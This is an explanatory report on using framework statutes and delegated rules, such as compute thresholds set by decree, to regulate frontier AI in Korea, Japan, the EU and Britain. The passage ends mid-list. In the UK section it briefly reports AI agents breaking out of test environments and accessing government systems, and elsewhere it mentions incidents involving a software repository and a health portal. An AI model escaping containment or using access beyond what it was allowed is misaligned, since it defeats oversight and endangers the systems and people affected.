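# Framework statutes as a way to regulate frontier AI risk as capabilities grow

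## Framework statutes, delegated rules and frontier AI

A framework statute, or basic act, is an act of parliament that sets goals, principles and institutions for a policy area and leaves most of the binding detail to rules the government makes later. South Korea and Japan both used this form for their first general laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union put far more of the detail in the text of its AI Act. The choice matters most for the few most advanced AI models, because their abilities can change considerably in the time a parliament needs to pass an amendment.

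Korean and Japanese lawmakers have long used framework statutes. Young-Do Park (2006), in *A Study of Model Legislation*, counted 43 Korean framework acts, beginning with one on small and medium-sized enterprises in 1966. Nearly half dated from 2000 or later. Most gave policy directions and organised the government's own work, and few affected citizens' rights and obligations. Park also noted that abstract provisions leave the government broad discretion, which may lead ministries to disagree about how to carry them out. The Japanese understanding is much the same. MLIT's *「基本法」とは* ("What is a 'basic law'?"), a one-page explainer from Japan's infrastructure ministry, reproduces a legal dictionary entry describing basic laws as statutes that set policy for an important field, often create a special body to pursue it, and rarely affect people's rights and duties directly.

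An invented example shows how the form differs from a detailed statute. Suppose a legislature wants developers to check whether their most powerful models could help someone attack a power grid. A detailed statute might read:

> A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations shall have an accredited laboratory test whether the model can help a user disable an electricity network. The developer shall send the results to the ministry 30 days before release and shall not release a model that fails. The fine for a breach is 2 per cent of worldwide turnover.

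A framework statute might read:

> A developer of a model above the scale that the government sets by decree shall identify and reduce serious risks to public safety. The minister shall determine the methods by notice.

A developer who reads the detailed version knows whom it covers, what to test, the deadline and the penalty for failure. Under the framework version, the developer can't know any of this until officials write the decree and the notice. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, the detailed statute will miss those models until the legislature amends it, whereas under the framework statute the cabinet can lower the computation threshold in the decree. But the cabinet can also raise the threshold, and the minister can delay the notice for years.

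### From act to guideline

Delegated rules are binding rules that a government, minister or agency makes under a power granted by statute. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Korean Legislation System* ranks Korea's rules from the constitution down through acts, presidential decrees, ordinances of the prime minister and the ministries, and administrative rules. A lower rule may not contradict a higher one, and the executive may legislate only on matters that an act delegates or that are necessary to enforce the act. Four of these levels matter for AI, which is the responsibility of the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT).

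| Rung | Who approves it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The National Assembly | Yes |
| Enforcement decree | The State Council (the cabinet) and the president, with no vote in the Assembly | Yes, within the limits of the act |
| Ministerial notice (*gosi*) | One ministry | Yes, if an act or decree delegates the matter to it |
| Guideline | The ministry, often with one of its agencies | Not by itself |

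The Korea Legislation Research Institute lists the steps a government bill must go through before it reaches the National Assembly: consultation between ministries, publication of the draft for at least 20 days, a review by the Regulatory Reform Committee if the bill restricts rights or imposes obligations, a legal review, and approval by the State Council. In the Assembly, a standing committee, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee and the full house each consider the bill. After the State Council approves a decree, it needs only the president's signature, countersigned by the prime minister and the ministers concerned.

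South Korea's AI rules give some idea of how much time delegation saves. The AI act took more than four years from first bill to final vote. Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) dates MSIT's draft decree to September 2025 and the final one to 21 January 2026, about four months later. That period included 40 days of public comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Four months somewhat understates the time the decree took, because MSIT had set a task force to work on it in January 2025. But the task force was drafting a full set of rules from scratch, and changing one number in an existing decree should take less work.

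The table simplifies the legal standing of notices. They are administrative rules, the lowest rank, which agencies make mainly to guide their own conduct, but some have significant effects outside the agency. Asia Business Daily's *The Importance of Administrative Rules for Substantive Rule of Law*, an opinion column, counts about 19,000 administrative rules and notes that laws delegate to some of them matters that directly affect citizens' rights and obligations. Guidelines do not carry this delegated authority. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who took part in the debate over the AI act, notes that MSIT's guidelines do not bind the courts. Companies still have good reason to read them, because the ministry that issued them can also investigate and fine companies.

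In Korea, Article 32 of the act states the safety duty for the largest AI systems, a decree sets the scale at which the duty starts to apply, a notice covers methods and reporting, and a guideline explains the rest.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today, which makes the definition awkward to write into law. Legislators need a test that developers can apply before release, but nobody can fully measure what a model can do before it exists. Many have therefore based the test on the amount of computation used to train the model.

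During training, computers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over and over as they work through text and other data. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single sum or multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOPS is a speed, operations per second, and news reports often mix up the two.) A common rule of thumb for language models is:

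training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP.

Compute serves as a proxy for capability because the two have tended to rise together. When developers increase a model's size and its training data together, its prediction errors fall along a fairly regular curve, and broader abilities have usually followed. Compute is also a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, and the chips and electricity needed for large training runs are hard to hide. A high threshold spares small firms without a special exemption.

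A compute threshold is the quantity of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, while the Korean decree starts at 10^26, ten times as much. An AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need a month, or most of a year for 10^26. According to Park, the Korean duty applies only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

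The proxy has growing weaknesses. Park argues that Korea should reconsider its threshold because newer systems owe much of their ability to inference compute, the computation they use to work on a problem after training. A count of training operations leaves this out. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of training, so a fixed threshold can cover a less capable older model and miss a better one that needed less compute to train.

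The largest training runs have grown so fast that a remote threshold can quickly become relevant. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In March 2026 data cited by Park, the research group Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, both released in 2025. That is up to 25 times as much compute in a little over two years. Park calls such figures speculative, and in September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met the 10^26 standard, though the government expected some to do so. Both GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 were already on the market by then, so the disagreement is over how much compute they used, and a ministry that wants the true figure has to get it from the developer. The dangers that worry governments have grown along with the models. The Bletchley Declaration, which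 28 countries and the EU signed in 2023, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology and raised the possibility of losing control of such systems. By 2026 developers were selling models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and an agent that can operate its owner's computer network may also be able to attack someone else's.

### The Korean and Japanese acts

Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, on 26 December 2024. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the first attempt at such a law to July 2020. The act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the purpose clause covers both the protection of human rights and dignity and national competitiveness,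 and a chapter of the act promotes the AI industry. Unlike the older framework acts, it also puts duties on companies. Some concern transparency, and others apply to "high-impact AI", meaning AI in listed sensitive fields such as health care, energy and hiring. A separate set of safety duties covers systems above the compute threshold, which the law firm Cooley and others call "high-performance AI". The act's text offers "scant detail" on the scope of these duties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But the government can move the compute threshold and add fields to the high-impact list by decree. MSIT can investigate, order a company to correct or suspend a service, and impose fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year in which MSIT generally defers investigations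 and fines, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life.

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, and the remaining chapters, on a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters, were in force by September. The headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, first met on 12 September, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. The act's purpose is to promote AI research, development and use, and the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* states the ambition to be the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use the technology. White & Case's lawyers class the act as a "fundamental law", although the words "basic act" do not appear in its title. It grants much weaker powers than the Korean act. Ministers can draw up plans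 and guidelines, make inquiries and give advice, and businesses have a duty to cooperate but face no penalty if they refuse. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the cabinet can fill in the act by order only on the affairs of the headquarters and the date on which some chapters take effect. The government issued its guidelines and its first plan in December 2025 and intends to revise the plan at least once a year. The government can therefore change its advice quickly, but the act gives it no power to order a developer to test a model.

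### The question and the three views

The question is whether framework statutes let a government tighten its rules in time for more capable models. Tightening means widening the coverage of safety duties, making them stricter or enforcing them more. Loosening means the reverse, and includes delay. A government can use delegated power to do either. A cabinet that can lower a threshold within months can raise it just as fast, and unless the statute sets a deadline, it can also do nothing while the technology advances. In Japan, the government may also be unable to tighten its rules through plans and advice alone.

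Some people argue that legislatures should set the principles, aims and institutions, and leave details such as numerical thresholds to officials who can revise them. The Japanese version of this approach is called "agile governance". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, the idea is that rigid rules fixed in advance by a legislature soon become obsolete in a field like AI and may hold back innovation.

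Critics of ministerial discretion want important safety duties written into the statute, where a minister cannot weaken them. They ask who will pressure the officials, and in which direction. When MSIT published its draft decree, Korean civil society groups called the resulting regulation "virtually non-existent", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported, while industry complained that it would harm competitiveness.

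A third camp cares most about legal certainty. Developers have to plan training runs and product launches long before a ministry finishes its rules, so they want to know early what the law will require. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes the Korean act for broad definitions that cover ordinary tools and for "blunt" obligations, including compute thresholds. It argues that regulators should instead judge how systems perform.

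These camps disagree partly about facts. Supporters of delegation expect officials to act sooner than a parliament would, while critics expect this mainly when industry wants relief. Evidence of how such powers have been used in the past can help to decide between these views. The camps also disagree about which mistake is worse. A threshold written into the act is public and can't be changed quietly, but it may stay in force long after it has stopped identifying the dangerous models. The government can correct a threshold set by decree, but developers then risk a change during a training run they have already paid for.

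## The case for setting principles first and delegating the detail

Supporters of delegation start from a mismatch in timing. Put as strongly as possible, their argument runs like this:

1. Legislatures act slowly and seldom. An AI law takes years to pass, and the next chance to amend it may be years away.
2. The capabilities of frontier models change within months.
3. Safety practice is too immature to fix in statute. Nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards are good enough, so a detailed act would probably require the wrong ones.
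4. A regulator can learn from what developers do and revise its rules without a new act.
5. A regulator needs years to hire experts and gain experience, so it has to exist before the most dangerous models do.

Parliament should therefore grant authority early, state the aims in the act, and leave thresholds, tests and reporting formats to later rules.

Good evidence supports the first two premises. Korea's act took years to pass, while its decree took only months. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models only from August 2026. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, defends the Act on the grounds that legislators added those duties during the negotiations, as the technology changed. But a draft is much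 easier to rewrite than an act in force. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, calculate that the computation behind the most capable models grew 786-million-fold between 2010 and May 2024, doubling about every six months.

Legislatures can revise technical detail quickly, though, at least when they have another state's text to copy. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model, and set a $100 million floor on compute cost. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

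Delegation may also help the first act pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with foreign rules, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have been significant obstacles to legislation. A bill that leaves the numbers to a regulator gives legislators less to disagree about.

### Principles and rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the third premise, and later British proposals build on it. Most of its authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford.

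A rule prescribes or prohibits a specific behaviour, as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour does. A principle states an aim, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and leaves people to work out how to meet it. An AI rule might require developers to run a named testing protocol before release, while a principle might say only that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Policymakers decide what a rule requires when they write it, whereas a company decides how to meet a principle when it acts, and the regulator then judges whether it did enough.

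| | Specific rules | Broad principles |
|---|---|---|
| What policymakers must know first | Which behaviour is adequate | Only the result they want |
| Who works out how to comply | Policymakers | The developer |
| Legal certainty | Higher | Lower, with a risk of arbitrary decisions |
| Updating | Frequent, and often difficult | Less frequent |
| Typical failure | Companies tick boxes or exploit loopholes | Companies do too little or too much, and responsibility blurs |
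| Cost of enforcement | Often lower | Often higher, because officials judge case by case |

Suppose a rule requires developers to test each model on 500 set questions about pathogens before release. Officials can check compliance in an afternoon. But if the next model answers the questions badly and can operate laboratory software as an agent, its developer may follow the rule and still release something dangerous. Under a principle, the developer would have to look for that danger itself, and the regulator would need enough expertise to notice if it hadn't.

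Schuett and colleagues think specific rules suit risks that experts understand well and that a known behaviour reliably reduces. They also favour specific rules where legal certainty matters a great deal. The law can leave companies more freedom if their incentives roughly match the public interest. Otherwise, it should either prescribe their behaviour or have them closely supervised. In their view, the choice of who writes the detail depends on which body has the expertise and information, how often the text will need updating, whose incentives match the public interest, and whether the delegating body can oversee the one that writes.

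The authors apply these tests to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. One is the scaling policy, a company's written plan for which capabilities it will test for, what safeguards each would trigger, and when it would pause development. They would keep this requirement abstract because the risks and the capability tests are unsettled and experts disagree widely about which safeguards would be adequate. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies don't know enough to specify the details. By contrast, the authors think the law can already specify the categories of information that developers must report.

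This supports framework statutes less directly than it may seem, because how specific a requirement is and who writes it are separate matters. Korea's compute threshold, for example, is set by decree but is as exact as any number in an act. Schuett and colleagues warn against too much detail at every level, including regulations and voluntary standards. In their scheme, a fairly abstract act with detailed decrees under it is close to ordinary rule-based regulation. They want the regulator to supervise at first and to write many detailed rules only later.

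### From supervision to specific rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that the law initially require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor how developers do this, and governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, before deploying a new model. Regulators would need investigative powers and the discretion to correct bad practices, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. The regime should rely more on specific rules as best practices emerge and regulators become more capable.

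The proposal rests on seven assumptions. The first three favour principles: the risks are poorly understood and changing, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to invent better ones. The next two are that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited knowledge and information, which is why supervision and expertise are needed. Supporters of the proposal admit that the incentive problem affects rules as well as principles, since a company that interprets a principle in its own favour may also game a rule.

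The sixth assumption is that officials, with help from outside experts if necessary, can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Much of the case depends on this assumption, which is open to doubt. A reviewer who could not have designed a test may not see what it leaves out. The last assumption is that frontier developers are few and rich enough to cope with uncertain law. The authors accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if any of the seven assumptions is wrong, especially if adequate safety measures already exist or if academics and others can improve them as well as developers can.

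Past experience gives mixed support for starting with principles and moving to rules. American nuclear regulators did the reverse, starting with specific requirements and moving towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note an important difference from AI, where companies know more than officials. The US military developed nuclear technology first, so officials initially knew more than industry. British financial regulation, another of their examples, is a more worrying precedent. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) notes that the legal scholar Julia Black has traced the rise of principles-based regulation in finance and its retreat after the crisis.

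Later writers have made the proposal more concrete. Ritchie and colleagues reduce the principles to three duties: developers must not impose intolerable risks on society, must protect their models from theft, and must give relevant information to regulators, other companies and users. They also suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time. It would keep pace with growth without being amended, although an older model could fall outside the law while still dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends thresholds that governments can readily update. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from AI, offers the EU's code of practice as a working example. Developers can use the voluntary code to demonstrate compliance, and officials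 can update it without amending the Act.

### A narrow bill for Britain

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) applied the argument to a bill that the new Labour government was then drafting. The institute, founded by the former prime minister, wrote the paper with academics and took contributions from industry and civil society. It advised that if the government wanted a narrow bill on frontier safety, the act should contain few technical details and leave most questions about thresholds, access to models, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to departments, regulators and expert bodies. The institute considered it premature to put thresholds in primary law because compute and training cost are both imperfect measures. It expected that a combination of several measures would be needed, with regular updates.

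Some matters would still belong in the bill:

- definitions of terms such as "frontier AI", "public safety" and "open source";
- the scope of the duties, which would at first fall only on well-resourced developers of highly capable systems;
- the legal status of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, as an independent technical adviser that does not regulate;
- enforcement powers, even if the government expected to use them only rarely.

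Definitions are difficult for this approach because a precise definition of "frontier AI" determines whom the law covers, but is hard to write without the kind of threshold that the paper proposes to delegate.

Until a regulator was in place, the relevant ministers could impose penalties on the basis of AISI's evidence, though the paper warned against politicising enforcement. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as an example of what can go wrong when an institution is left unfinished. An earlier government had planned to make the centre independent but never did, which the paper said reduced the centre's effectiveness.

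Markus Anderljung co-wrote both papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, so these British proposals are not independent of one another. Employees of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta also contributed to the Institute's paper, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

The Tony Blair Institute also told ministers not to rush, which is in tension with the fifth premise. It judged the risks from existing models to be limited and suggested early 2025 as a good time to introduce a bill. Delegation saves no time until parliament passes a statute that delegates powers. In November 2026 the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. By then AI agents had broken out of test environments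 and accessed government systems.

### Expertise, access and the will to act

If the regulator lacks expertise, the fourth premise fails. Officials who can't assess a safety case will tend to accept what the developer sends them, and they won't know which specific rules to write later. Defenders answer that governments should recruit now and borrow outside knowledge in the meantime. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has more than 125 staff and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, Uuk reports. British spending looked lopsided in 2024, when the Tony Blair Institute compared £10 million for existing regulators with £400 million up to the end of the decade for AISI, which it did not want to act as a regulator. Ritchie and colleagues would have AISI advise a separate regulator, which could work if the advice reached people with the power to use it.

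Without access to models and incident reports, the regulator has nothing to learn from, and the fourth premise fails again. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models for testing before release. Two years later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation still did not guarantee such access, and it listed the lack of statutory powers among ten gaps in British law. Schuett and colleagues address this problem by including duties to share information and powers to investigate in their plan. The Tony Blair Institute is more cautious because it worries that if Britain asks for too much, other countries will demand the same and put companies' trade secrets at risk.

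Even a duty written into the act may not be enough. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, argues that the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends on one definition of uncertain scope. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Because a regulator can't revise its rules in response to incidents it never hears about, an argument for delegation has to treat access and reporting as matters for the statute, with definitions broad enough to work. The regulator can choose the reporting form later.

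Even if all five premises are true, a regulator may still lack the will to act. The premises establish only that it could tighten the rules in time. If it doesn't, the rules may drift, losing force as the technology changes and the text stays the same. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. Regulators face the same pressures as ministers. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in January 2025 the government replaced the head of the Competition and Markets Authority after finding the authority's plans to promote growth insufficient.

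Defenders mostly respond with proposals for institutional design. Ritchie and colleagues want an independent regulator with enforcement powers, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) likewise calls for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". A legislature can also set deadlines. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), a summary of a US bill, lists a 180-day deadline for three sets of rules. Uuk concedes that the European system will depend on political willingness to enforce difficult decisions.

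A defender of delegation could add that a government reluctant to regulate would hardly have put strict rules in the act itself. This argument has some force in Britain, where the government usually controls the Commons majority. It is much weaker if legislators were ready to write a strict duty into the act, perhaps just after a serious accident, but left it to a minister who did nothing.

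## The case that delegation leaves safety to ministers' discretion

A minister who leaves a delegated power unused usually breaks no law, and parliament has few ways to make the minister use it. Critics of framework statutes expect this to happen often with frontier AI, because companies will press ministers to wait and because waiting needs no announcement. Some critics also object to delegating the power at all, however ministers use it. That objection is much older than AI, and two committees of the British House of Lords restated it at length in 2021.

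### Skeleton bills

Two House of Lords committees published reports together in 2021. *Democracy Denied?*, by the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, covers the powers that bills give to ministers, and *Government by Diktat*, by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, covers the rules that ministers then make. They mainly criticised the "skeleton bill", a framework bill with so little policy in it that ministers' regulations decide how the law operates. In its first five years or so, the Delegated Powers Committee had called only four bills skeletal. The number had since grown markedly, and one of the later bills let ministers rewrite almost all the rules on medicines and medical devices.

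Members objected because Parliament checks regulations far less closely than bills. Each house can amend a bill line by line over several days, but it can only accept or reject regulations as a whole. It debates them once at most, and doesn't debate most of them. Between 1968 and 2021 the government lost six votes on regulations in the Lords. After the most recent defeat, over tax credits in 2015, ministers set up a review of the Lords' powers. Korea's National Assembly has even less control, because an enforcement decree needs no vote there.

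Both committees accept that ministers need some delegated powers. They want the main policy in the bill and only its detailed implementation in regulations. A compute threshold is hard to classify in this way. Officials will need to revise the number, which makes it look like detail, but it also decides which companies owe any safety duty.

The committees and the supporters of delegation disagree most about what to do when policy is unsettled. Dame Elizabeth Gardiner, the government's chief legislative drafter, told the committees that ministers sometimes introduce a bill before anyone can work out the detailed policy. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee answered that such legislation "must always be premature". Schuett and colleagues also assume that the details can't yet be settled, but conclude that parliament should legislate now, in broad terms. The committee's answer suits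 subjects that can wait, but if a parliament waits for experts to agree on AI safeguards, nobody regulates frontier models in the meantime. A skeleton bill doesn't always save time, though. Gardiner recalled that the Childcare Bill of 2015 stalled for months while the policy "caught up with the legislation".

Between them, the two committees proposed several remedies:

- Ministers should declare when a bill is skeletal and justify it in full.
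- In exceptional cases, the Delegated Powers Committee should have time to question a minister before the first general debate on a bill.
- Parliament should see regulations under skeleton powers in draft and be able to propose amendments.
- Ministers should consult on such regulations and report the results to Parliament.
- Without convincing reasons, ministers should not make what is in effect law through guidance, protocols and similar documents.

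The last proposal is relevant to the lower levels of Korea's hierarchy of rules. During the first Covid lockdown, British official guidance allowed one form of exercise a day, although the regulations contained no such limit. The Delegated Powers Committee was also concerned that sub-delegation, in which a minister's rule delegates the power again, could erode accountability more than ordinary delegation. A Korean notice made under a decree is a form of sub-delegation.

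The government replied to *Democracy Denied?* (2022) in January 2022 and to *Government by Diktat* (2022) six days later. At a joint hearing that July, transcribed in *Government responses to the DPRRC and SLSC's special reports* (2022), the chair called the replies "almost wholly negative". Mark Spencer, then Leader of the House of Commons, countered that the government had accepted 14 of the Delegated Powers Committee's 22 recommendations in full or in part. Officials had written the committee's principles into their guide to drafting bills. Baroness Evans, the Leader of the Lords, said that too much detail in an act on a fast-moving sector, such as digital technology, could force Parliament to change it "time and time again". Lord Lisvane replied that this supported the committees, because Parliament should approve the aim and regulations could settle how to achieve it.

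The government would not agree to label bills as skeletal. Lord True argued on its behalf that a precise definition would be difficult and that ministers must balance detail against the ability to act quickly, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Democracy Denied (DPRRC Report) Debate* (2023). He conceded that it was "a matter of concern" that so many peers thought the balance was wrong.

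A change of government made less difference than critics had hoped. RevDem's *Practicing What They Preach(ed)?* (2025) points out that Labour introduced both its product safety bill and its employment rights bill as framework bills. The Institute for Government noted that Labour's Attorney General, Lord Hermer, promised a "reset" in October 2024 in how ministers choose between acts and regulations, but RevDem saw no change in practice the following January. Governments in general seem to use framework bills habitually, probably because they are all short of parliamentary time.

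The Lords reports only partly support the critics' case on AI safety, because the peers were worried about ministers doing too much without scrutiny, while safety advocates mostly worry that ministers will do too little. The listed remedies all apply when a minister asks for a power or uses it, so none would require a minister to make a rule. A tougher procedure for regulations would also slow down a minister who wanted to lower a compute threshold quickly.

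### Why companies may out-organise the public

Capture means steering a regulator towards the interests of the firms it regulates. Most of the theory comes from two American economists, Mancur Olson and George Stigler. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries seek out regulation and, as a rule, obtain it for their own benefit.

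Take an invented case. A ministry drafts a notice that requires outside testing of every frontier model. The tests will cost five developers $50 million each, or $250 million in total. They will also reduce the risk of a serious accident, which is worth $10 to each of 50 million citizens, or $500 million. The notice is worth adopting, but it may well fail:

1. Each developer has $50 million at stake and can sensibly spend a few million on lawyers, engineers and lobbyists. No citizen will spend more than $10 worth of time on the matter.
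2. Citizens will benefit from the notice whether or not they help to defend it, so most leave the work to others. This is Olson's free-rider problem. Five companies can see which of them isn't contributing, and one may have enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign.
3. The dispute is technical. Journalists cover a vote on an AI act, but few will cover a consultation on how to count training compute. The developers also hold most of the data that officials need.
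4. Officials and ministers hear mainly from one side. They need the companies' cooperation, and some may hope to work for them later. In Stigler's account, an industry can also offer politicians votes and money.
5. Rulemaking doesn't end. A public campaign can win one vote in parliament and then dissolve, while the companies keep their staff for the decree, the notice and every later revision.

The fifth step matters most to the case against delegation, because companies lobby parliaments too. Stigler's evidence came largely from laws. He found that in the early 1930s American states tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete. State legislatures were largely responsible for those limits. His findings support the view that organised interests shape regulation, but do not show that a ministry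 is easier to capture than a parliament.

Stigler also expected established firms to want rules that keep out new competitors. A large AI developer might support costly licensing for this reason. But a duty that applies only above a very high compute threshold covers the leading developers and not their smaller rivals, so the leading developers have good reason to want it to be light.

The theory can't be the whole truth, since governments have imposed many costly rules on well-organised industries. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), explained such cases by pointing to campaigners who use a scandal or disaster to rouse a normally inattentive public. Officials also depend less on what companies tell them if they have their own testing laboratory, and publishing drafts and the comments on them makes it harder to concede something quietly. Rival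 interests can also help. Banks, insurers and power companies stand to lose if an AI model helps criminals break into their networks, and they can afford engineers and lawyers of their own. These defences are strongest just after an accident and weakest during routine revisions of technical notices, through which much of the regulation under a framework statute is made.

### How an unchanged threshold loses force

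A threshold can lose force even if nobody lobbies to weaken it. In 2004 the political scientist Jacob Hacker used "drift" to describe how American social programmes protected people less over time because the risks they faced changed and the rules did not. A compute threshold drifts as training becomes more efficient, because developers can then reach the same capability with less compute.

Estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency vary. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three that come out at roughly three to four times a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six. At a gain of three times a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need a third as much in a year and a ninth as much in two. In general:

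compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly gain)^*t*

A model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP is at the edge of the Korean threshold, so equally capable models fall below it almost at once. This takes longer for a larger model. The last column of the table starts from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after 1 year to match a 10^26 model | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until a match for a 5 × 10^26 model needs less than 10^26 |
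|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 28 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 18 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 8 months |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. At three times a year, a developer could match it with less than 10^26 FLOP by about the end of 2026, before Korea's grace period for fines is due to end. After a little over two years, a match for a 10^26 model would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

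The true rate could be well outside the middle of the table. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that a gain of ten times a year or more is possible, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its much higher figure on the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. One commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends on a few models, including Grok 3 and Grok 4, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, 60 times a year is too high as a general rate, but 18 months may be too long for Grok 4.

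Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. A threshold that a regulator reviews every three years could be sound at one review and badly out of date soon afterwards.

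The largest training runs are also growing, which has the opposite effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth at about five times a year. If that continued from 5 × 10^26, the largest run would reach about 6 × 10^28 after three years, about 600 times the Korean threshold. An unchanged threshold would keep covering the newest and most capable models, and probably more of them each year.

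Whether this counts as drift depends on the law's purpose. A fixed threshold works quite well if the law is meant to supervise whichever models lead the field. But if it is meant to control a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold fails once someone can build that capability with less compute. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer that stays just under 10^26 FLOP could in three years train a model that would take about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP today, more than five times the estimate for Grok 4. Defenders may also have better models by then, which would help against computer attacks but perhaps less against a pathogen.

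*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that to detect training to a given capability, governments must monitor either a growing amount of compute or a large amount from the start. For a minister, that means repeatedly lowering the threshold. Each cut brings in smaller companies that had no reason to lobby before, so opposition is likely to grow, while doing nothing creates no new opponents. In Korea, a lower threshold might not be enough, because the duty covers only systems that also use state-of-the-art technology, and a cheap copy of last year's best model may not qualify.

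### What Korean civil society asked for

The Korean draft decree gave critics an early example of a ministry leaving a power unused. When MSIT opened the draft for comment in November 2025, Sangeun Lee (2025), reporting for the newspaper Hankyung, described three main criticisms:

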